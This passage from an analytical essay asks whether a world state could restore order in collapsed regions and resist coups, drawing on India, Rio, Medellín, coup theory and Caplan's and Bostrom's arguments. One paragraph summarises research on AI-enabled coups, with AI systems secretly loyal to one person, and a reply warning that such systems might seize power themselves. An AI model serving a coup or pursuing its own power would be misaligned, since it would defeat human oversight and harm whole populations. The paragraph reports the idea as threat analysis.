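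The Supreme Court limited the power in 1994, in *S. R. Bommai v. Union of India*. It ruled that judges can review the reasons for President's Rule and reinstate a dismissed government. If a chief minister's majority is in doubt, the state assembly must vote on it, and the governor's opinion is not enough. Central governments used Article 356 more than twice a year on average before the ruling and about once a year afterwards. The ruling probably explains much of the decline, but the national governments of those years were often coalitions that depended on regional parties, which gave them another reason for restraint.

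A central government may also wait too long when its political allies run the member state. In May 2023 fighting broke out between two ethnic groups in Manipur, a small state in north-east India. Crowds and militias took about 6,000 guns from police armouries, and armed villagers set up barricades between the two groups' areas. More than 250 people died. The same party governed India and Manipur, and the central government sent troops but left the chief minister in place. It imposed President's Rule in February 2025, after he had resigned and 21 months after the fighting began.

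A world government with India's power could act much faster than the Security Council. But a world president would face the same temptation as India's leaders, on a larger scale, to declare an inconvenient government failed. A court like India's would reduce the risk of abuse, but no court could easily have forced New Delhi to act sooner in Manipur.

### The army in Rio de Janeiro

Brazil's federal government tried to take back gang territory directly. On 16 February 2018 President Michel Temer put General Walter Braga Netto in charge of the police and prisons of Rio de Janeiro state until the end of the year. The state's governor agreed and kept his other powers. The general commanded roughly 50,000 police, and the armed forces joined them in raids on gang districts, sometimes with more than 4,000 soldiers.

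| Deaths in Rio de Janeiro state (approximate) | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murders | 5,350 | 4,950 | 4,000 |
| Killings by police | 1,130 | 1,530 | 1,810 |
| Total | 6,480 | 6,480 | 5,810 |

In the year of the intervention, murders in Rio fell by about 400 and killings by police rose by about 400, so roughly as many people died as before. Lorry robberies, a particular worry for businesses, fell by more than a tenth. The intervention may not have caused the fall in murders, because violent deaths across Brazil fell by about 11% that year, compared with 7% for murders in Rio. The larger drop in murders came in 2019, after the soldiers had left, and was also part of a national decline.

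An outside commander also has to work with the existing police, and some of Rio's police had close ties to criminal militias. A month into the intervention, gunmen murdered Marielle Franco, a city councillor who had criticised it. Two former police officers later confessed to taking part.

Brazil's federal government had everything a world state is supposed to have: a clear legal power, a national army, tax money and a willing local government. It was also dealing with a single state in a country with working courts. Ten months was still far too short to replace the gangs' authority. Seven years later, gangs still held the districts where the deadly raid of October 2025 took place.

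### Police stations and gangs in Medellín

Sending more soldiers to Rio for a few months did little, but a steady increase in ordinary government might do better. Medellín, a prosperous city of 2.6 million people with a professional bureaucracy, is a good place to check this. More than 350 small gangs, called *combos*, operate in its low- and middle-income neighbourhoods. In about a third of those neighbourhoods, residents told Blattman and colleagues that the gang did more than the state to provide security and settle disputes.

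The city may send more police to the places where gangs are strongest, so the researchers compared neighbouring blocks that happened to end up at different distances from their district headquarters. In 1987 the city redrew its internal borders and assigned policing, dispute resolution and family services to the new districts. Two neighbouring blocks might both have been 1,000 metres from the same headquarters before the change, and one of them might then have had to use a headquarters 400 metres further away. Over the following decades the city almost tripled its police per resident and raised security spending nearly twentyfold, and blocks closer to their headquarters received more of the growth.

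In 2019 the researchers surveyed nearly 7,000 residents and businesses and compared blocks on either side of the new borders. Where the new borders put a block 400 metres closer to the state, people found the state about 12% more accessible but also reported 23% more gang rule. The increase came mostly in neighbourhoods near profitable drug markets, and gangs in less profitable areas did not seem to react.

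This fits the idea that gangs keep order to keep the police away. Gang leaders also believed that governing made residents loyal, but the survey found no sign that it did. In the areas with the most drug money, people thought worse of both the gang and the state as each did more.

An earlier version of the study by Blattman and colleagues also reported an experiment in which the city increased services in selected neighbourhoods for two years. Gang rule did not decrease there either. Two years may be too short for residents to change whom they turn to, but the border comparison covers three decades.

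All the blocks in the study were in a city that already had police, so the result doesn't show what happens when a state arrives somewhere for the first time. Other researchers have found that combining services with military action weakened rural insurgents, perhaps because those groups depend less on local income. A world state might therefore have more success against a rural militia than against an urban drug gang. A monopoly on force at the top would not necessarily end criminal rule, since combos still govern in Colombia even though the government could defeat any one of them in a fight.

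### Whether distant rulers would know or care enough

One of Kant's objections to a universal monarchy, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, was that "the laws progressively lose their impact as the government increases its range". Officials in a world capital would know little about the clans of Mogadishu or the gangs of Port-au-Prince. They might also care less. Black citizens of North Carolina, which had about one-fortieth of the American population in 1900, could not get the president to act, and Haiti has only about one seven-hundredth of the world's population.

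In the American cases, distance from Washington by itself explains little about where the federal government sent troops. It sent them to New Orleans, more than 1,500 kilometres away, but not to Wilmington, about 500 kilometres away. Distance can even help, because outsiders may be more impartial. James Madison argued in *The Federalist* in 1788 that an armed minority might overpower the majority in a state, and that representatives of the other states would make good umpires because they were "not heated by the local flame". Wilmington's own militia joined the killing, which soldiers from another state, such as Ohio, might not have done.

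Whether the centre regards the victims as its own people seems to matter more. In a review of the book *World Peace Through World Law*, published under the same title, Lehman (1958) objected, much as Morgenthau did, that shared values have to come before common institutions. That is a serious difficulty for a world state, though Lehman made national unity sound easier than it is. Americans shared a constitution and a language in 1898, but a great many of them did not think Black citizens' votes deserved protection.

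Governments are also reluctant to give the UN even a small military force of its own. One proposal would create an emergency service of 13,500 soldiers, police and civilians. According to The Fletcher School's *Why We Need International Standing Civilian Protection Service*, the world is not ready for a standing force of even 13,000.

Federalists answer the worry about distance by saying that a world government would leave schools, taxes and ordinary policing to national and local governments, which know their own people, and would handle only what those governments can't. This is a good answer for normal times, but after a coup or a collapse the local government has itself failed. Someone then has to decide who the rightful officials are and run the police until they can return. A world government limited to preventing war, as Clark wanted, would have no authority to do this. If it had the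 authority, it could also misuse it, as India's central governments did.

Careful rules could make a world government's help more reliable. A world constitution might oblige the world government to send troops within days when an elected government asks for them, and let the troops stay only if the assembly votes for it every six months. A court could review both decisions. The American constitution already had something like the first rule in 1877, when Louisiana's Republican claimant to the governorship asked for help and President Hayes sent the soldiers back to barracks. Hayes could do so partly because two men claimed to be governor, and the rule did not settle which of them had the right to ask.

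## Whether a world state could itself be seized or collapse

President Hayes could send the soldiers in New Orleans back to barracks because they obeyed him. A world government would depend just as heavily on its army's obedience. If that army could defeat any warlord or junta, its commanders might use it to rule. The medieval Italian poet Dante thought a world monarch would be free of such ambition because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a ruler who possessed everything would have nothing left to want. His argument does not cover the monarch's generals, who would possess less and could still want more.

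### Who guards the guards

Wendt takes from Kavka a regress in which every guard needs another guard. The regress doesn't end with the ruler, because in Hobbes's theory the ruler's authority depends on a monopoly of force, which lasts only as long as the soldiers obey.

Rome's own soldiers overthrew its rulers twice in AD 193. Members of the Praetorian Guard, the emperor's bodyguard, killed the emperor Pertinax and sold his office to the highest bidder. Septimius Severus, who commanded an army on the Danube, then marched on Rome, took the throne and replaced the guardsmen with his own soldiers.

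An army strong enough to protect a government is also strong enough to overthrow it. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. McMahon and Slantchev (2015) modeled it in *The Guardianship Dilemma* and found that the usual reasoning leaves out the fact that a general who overthrows the government inherits its enemies.

In their model, a ruler gives a general an army of strength *x*, while the ruler's own guard has strength 1. The general can stay loyal or attempt a coup, which succeeds with probability *x*/(*x* + 1). Whoever holds power then faces a threat of size *T*, such as an invasion or a rebellion, and the general's army defeats it with probability *x*/(*x* + *T*). Ruling is worth 1 to him, his present privileges are worth *b*, and attempting a coup costs him *c*. He stays loyal if

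*b* · *x*/(*x* + *T*) ≥ *x*/(*x* + 1) · *x*/(*x* + *T*) − *c*.

Suppose *b* is 0.25, *c* is 0.3 and *x* is 4. With no threat, loyalty is worth 0.25 to him and a coup is worth 0.5, so he rebels. With a threat of size 4, he has only an even chance of surviving it. Loyalty is then worth 0.125 and a coup 0.1, so he stays loyal.

A successful world state would have no foreign enemies and few rebels. If *T* is zero, the general in this example is loyal only if his army is at most about 1.2 times as strong as the ruler's guard, and an army that weak probably couldn't deal with warlords. *Appendix C*, an online supplement to the article, describes the same danger in ordinary countries. A general who was loyal during a war may turn on the government once the enemy is gone, so rulers have a reason to keep rivalries alive, and a world government could find enemies only among its own citizens.

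It could pay its officers better instead. If *b* rose to 0.6, the general would stay loyal even with an army up to nine times as strong as the guard. Egypt's president Hosni Mubarak gave his army privileges of this kind and let it run businesses, but in February 2011 it stood aside while protesters forced him out. Paine (2022) argues in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that soldiers can betray a ruler by refusing to fight for him, and that a capable army stays loyal only against a movement that threatens the whole elite. This might help the subjects of a world despot, because the army could let him fall without wanting to rule.

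In McMahon and Slantchev's model, a ruler who knows how serious a threat is can always prevent a coup by limiting the army, though the army may then be too weak to defeat the threat. Coups happen when the general knows more than the ruler. If the ruler expects a large threat and pays for a large army, but the general knows the threat is small, the general can use the army against the ruler. McMahon and Slantchev expect such disagreements to grow during a long peace, which is the main thing a world state is supposed to provide, because neither side then has recent evidence of the threat.

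### What officers expect of one another

In the model, the army is a single general, but a real plotter needs other officers to follow him, and each of them is guessing what the rest will do. Singh calls this a coordination game in *Seizing Power*, which draws on 300 hours of interviews and 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* contrasts this with treating a coup as a battle, won by the stronger side, or an election, won by the more popular side.

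Singh uses "making a fact" to mean creating a belief that makes itself true. *Power Lies Trembling*, a review of three books, notes that a coup can swing quickly toward success or failure once expectations begin to shift. The role of expectations also helps explain why coups seldom kill many people, since officers don't want to sacrifice their soldiers for a side they expect to lose.

A coup can fail even when its plotters command the army. All the senior Soviet officers supported the coup of August 1991, yet it failed within three days. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* points out that holding a broadcaster isn't always enough either, and suggests that a government's popularity or its officers' loyalty may decide whether anyone believes the plotters' message. That seems right, but when Turkish plotters took over the state broadcaster in 2016 and lost, officers also heard a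 competing message, because President Erdoğan appeared on another channel by video call that night and urged people to resist.

If Singh is right, plotters could seize a world state without conquering the world. Today, a coup broadcast in one capital gives officers in other countries no reason to obey. In a single world army, every officer would have to guess whether the rest were about to accept the new commander. Capozza argues in *When Coups Win* that weapons, command and closeness to the centre matter in a coup, and that more people alone add nothing. So a world state's large population may offer it little protection.

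The size and variety of a world state's army might offer more protection against a coup. McMahon and Slantchev suggest that very large and complex armies may be harder to organise for a coup, which could explain why the Soviet, Chinese and North Korean armies have mostly stayed out of politics. Officers from a hundred countries might also find it hard to trust one another with a plot. A world state would probably be most at risk in its early years, because it would not yet have survived any coup attempts. Little (2017), in *Coordination, Learning, and Coups*, argues that surviving such attempts makes a regime safer because officers learn that it is strong.

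A president can also start the seizure. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Prosecutors say he told them to break in and fire if necessary, according to Lawfare, and at least three generals appear to have helped with the planning. Civilians and politicians blocked the soldiers' way, and within hours the assembly voted to end martial law. The Constitutional Court later credited the public's resistance and the half-hearted way soldiers and police carried out their orders.

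Machines would not hesitate to help with a coup unless someone designed them to. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a leader could replace reluctant soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal, perhaps secretly, to one person. They recommend building military systems that refuse to help with a coup and letting several independent groups check them. A reader replied online that a plotter who relied this heavily on AI might lose power to it, because few people would be left to help him control it if its aims differed from his. Armies say they intend to keep humans in command. In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) counted 153 articles in the Chinese army's newspaper in 2025 that described the human commander as having the final decision over AI, up from 45 in 2018. But Xi Jinping has removed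 most of his top commanders while the army invests heavily in AI, and Lim thinks Xi may hope that machines can make up for the loss.

### One large risk or ten small ones

A world state could be much harder to seize than an ordinary country and still make the worst outcome, seizure of the whole world, more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world consists of ten equal states, each with a 1% chance of being seized in any year, and that a world state replacing them would have a 0.1% chance.

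| | Ten states, unrelated risks | Ten states, half of each risk shared | World state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected share of humanity newly under seized rule each year | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Yearly chance that everyone comes under it at once | 1 in 10²⁰ | About 1 in 200 | 1 in 1,000 |

The average person's risk of living through a new seizure is a tenth as high under the world state as under ten separate states. But the world state has about a 10% chance of being seized over a century, while the chance that all ten states are seized in the same year is negligible if their risks are unrelated.

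Linked risks can reverse the comparison. In the middle column, a single cause, such as a pandemic or a worldwide economic crash, brings down all ten states in one year out of 200. The world state is then safer by both measures. The two chances of total seizure become equal once a tenth of each state's risk is shared. However, ten states that fall together may fall to ten rival groups. That would be terrible, but if one group were less brutal, people could flee to its territory.

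These figures count only new seizures, but how long seizures last matters just as much. If a seizure in one of the ten states lasts ten years on average, about 9% of humanity lives under seized rule at a typical moment. People would spend less time under seized rule in the world state only if its seizures lasted less than a century on average. If they lasted 500 years on average, humanity would spend about a third of its time under seized rule.

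### A despot without neighbours

Kant expected a universal monarchy to become a "soulless despotism", destroy what was good in people and "finally lapse into anarchy". His ideal was a world republic of free and equal citizens, but he did not think states would agree to one. A world state that began by conquest would itself be a seizure of power. Rousseau thought only a revolution could create a federation of Europe, and that the revolution might do more harm in a moment than the federation would prevent for ages.

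In his 2008 essay *The Totalitarian Threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan explained why a world despotism might last. He noted that totalitarian governments have rarely fallen to revolts from below. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany, while the Soviet Union and China changed after new leaders lost faith in the old system. Richer and freer countries helped weaken that faith by showing that people could live better under another system. They also gave refuge to escapees. A government that let its economy stagnate also risked falling behind its rivals militarily. A totalitarian world government would face none of these pressures.

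Caplan put the chance that such a government would arise within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand at 5%. His estimate fell to 0.1% if the number of countries did not decrease, and rose to 25% if it fell to one. He admitted these numbers were guesswork, and nobody has the data to do much better. His argument that having fewer countries raises the risk is more convincing than the numbers, although foreign countries can also keep a bad government in power, and a world despot would not have that support. North Korea has survived beside a far richer South Korea for more than seventy years, and it would probably have fallen in 1950 if China had not sent troops.

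Wendt replies that a despotic world state would be unstable because its subjects would keep struggling for equal recognition. But his theory sets no limit on how long that struggle might take.

Unstable rule can last for centuries, as Sparta's rule over neighbouring Messenia did. The Spartans conquered Messenia and forced its people to work the land as helots, a class of serfs. The helots rebelled in the 460s BC, and Sparta took years to defeat them. Most Messenians became free only in 369 BC, roughly three centuries after the conquest, when an army from Thebes invaded. Under a world state, there would be no outside army to intervene. Haiti's slaves, by contrast, won their own freedom between 1791 and 1804, though France's wars with Britain and Spain helped them.

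How much longer a world despotism would last depends on how often outsiders bring despotisms down. If half the yearly chance of a despot's fall comes from abroad, removing foreign countries doubles his expected time in power. Nine-tenths would have to come from abroad for his rule to last ten times as long, the point at which the world state in the example loses its advantage. That share seems too high for ordinary juntas, many of which give way to elections, partly under pressure at home. It is more plausible for the most repressive governments, such as the Khmer Rouge, who killed more than a million Cambodians and lost power in 1979 because Vietnam invaded.

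### Inventions that one country could let loose

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that keeping many separate states could also be disastrous. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares inventing new technologies to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been helpful or had mixed effects. A black ball would be a technology that destroys civilisation by default, given how weakly the world is now policed. For example, if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb in a kitchen from common materials, a few murderous people among billions would have been enough to destroy many cities.

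Separate governments would each have to stop every such person. If 200 governments each had a 99.9% chance of success in a given year, the chance that at least one failed would be about 18%. Collapsed states would be weak points, because a warlord might sell protection to anyone with a laboratory. Bostrom concludes that surviving some inventions would require extremely effective policing within countries and global governance effective enough to make sure every country did its part. He recognises that both could help a tyrant, and he doesn't claim to know that such an invention is possible.

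Bostrom's argument is a good reason to want some authority that can act inside a collapsed state, but a weaker reason to want the limited world state that Wendt describes. An army that can defeat any gang in open battle may still miss a hidden laboratory. To find it, a government would need to watch people very closely, and that surveillance would also help it find dissidents. So the world state that best addressed Bostrom's worry would also come closest to the one Caplan feared. For a single dangerous material, inspectors with a right to enter any country might provide most of the protection at less risk.

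### If the world state broke up

A world state could also collapse without anyone seizing it. Wendt accepts that it might fall apart for a time. There would be no outside government to send troops, food or money, so any rescue would have to come from its own provinces.

Whether the provinces could help depends on what forces they had kept. Clark and Sohn's plan would leave them only lightly armed police. If one in twenty of the world force's 600,000 soldiers stayed together as hired gunmen after their pay stopped, those 30,000 would outnumber Haiti's gangs and be better trained. If the provinces had kept their own armies, most might survive much as the Soviet republics did, and some could help their neighbours. But provinces with armies could also break up the world state more easily.

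The Roman empire nearly collapsed in the third century. Between 235 and 284 its armies made and killed more than twenty emperors. Gaul and Britain broke away under one set of rulers and much of the east under another, and both defended their regions while the central government was in disorder. The emperor Aurelian, who had been a cavalry commander, reunited the empire by 274, but officers murdered him the next year. Provinces can therefore preserve order when the central government fails, but generals may be the ones who reunite the state.

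### Safeguards that also weaken the world state

Designers of a world state could try to make its force hard to seize, but each safeguard would also make a rescue harder.

| Safeguard | How it hinders a seizure | How it hinders a rescue |
|---|---|---|
| National contingents | Governments can recall their troops from an unlawful operation | They can recall them from a lawful one |
| Divided command | No one officer can move the whole force | Commanders may delay or fight one another |
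| Regional vetoes | One region can block a dangerous order | One region can protect a friendly junta |
| A right to secede | People keep refuges and possible rescuers outside | A junta can take its country out |

Divided command has the longest record, because many rulers have used a second armed force to counter their regular army. The political scientist Erica De Bruin found that this makes coups less likely to succeed. She also found that creating a new rival force can provoke a coup attempt, and that a failed attempt is then more likely to turn into civil war. McMahon and Slantchev add that measures that stop commanders from coordinating a plot can also stop them from coordinating a defence. A world force split among five rival commands might therefore be safe from a coup by any one general but still lose to a well-organised militia.

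Vetoes are probably too strict. Suppose ten regions vote on each operation, and each region has a 95% chance of approving a justified one and a 30% chance of approving an unjustified one. If the regions decide independently, requiring all ten votes would allow only about 60% of justified operations. Requiring seven would allow 99.9% of them and still block about 99% of unjustified ones. Real regions would not decide independently, since allies vote together and a rich region can buy votes, so a seven-vote rule would give less protection than in this example. A seven-vote rule still looks like a better compromise than the Security Council's veto.

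A right to secede addresses Caplan's worry most directly, because even one free country outside the world state could shelter refugees and show people another way to live. But a junta could also use that right, as three juntas did when they left ECOWAS. A constitution could allow secession only after a free vote, under a government that had not taken power by force. The world state would then have to judge which governments qualified, and a despot who controlled it would presumably block secession by ruling that none did.

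The size of the force may matter more than any of these rules. It needs to be able to defeat one junta or warlord at a time, but not all of them together. In Hirshleifer's contest formula, with a decisiveness of 3, a world force of 60 would win 96% of the contested territory against one regional army of 20, but only 18% against five such armies acting together. James Madison argued similarly in 1788 that state militias of nearly half a million men could resist a federal army of at most 30,000.

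Keeping regional armies for this purpose leaves in place some of the danger of war that a world state was supposed to end. It also makes safety depend on coordination again, because five regional commanders would have to trust one another enough to move against the capital together before the people who had seized it could offer each of them a separate deal.
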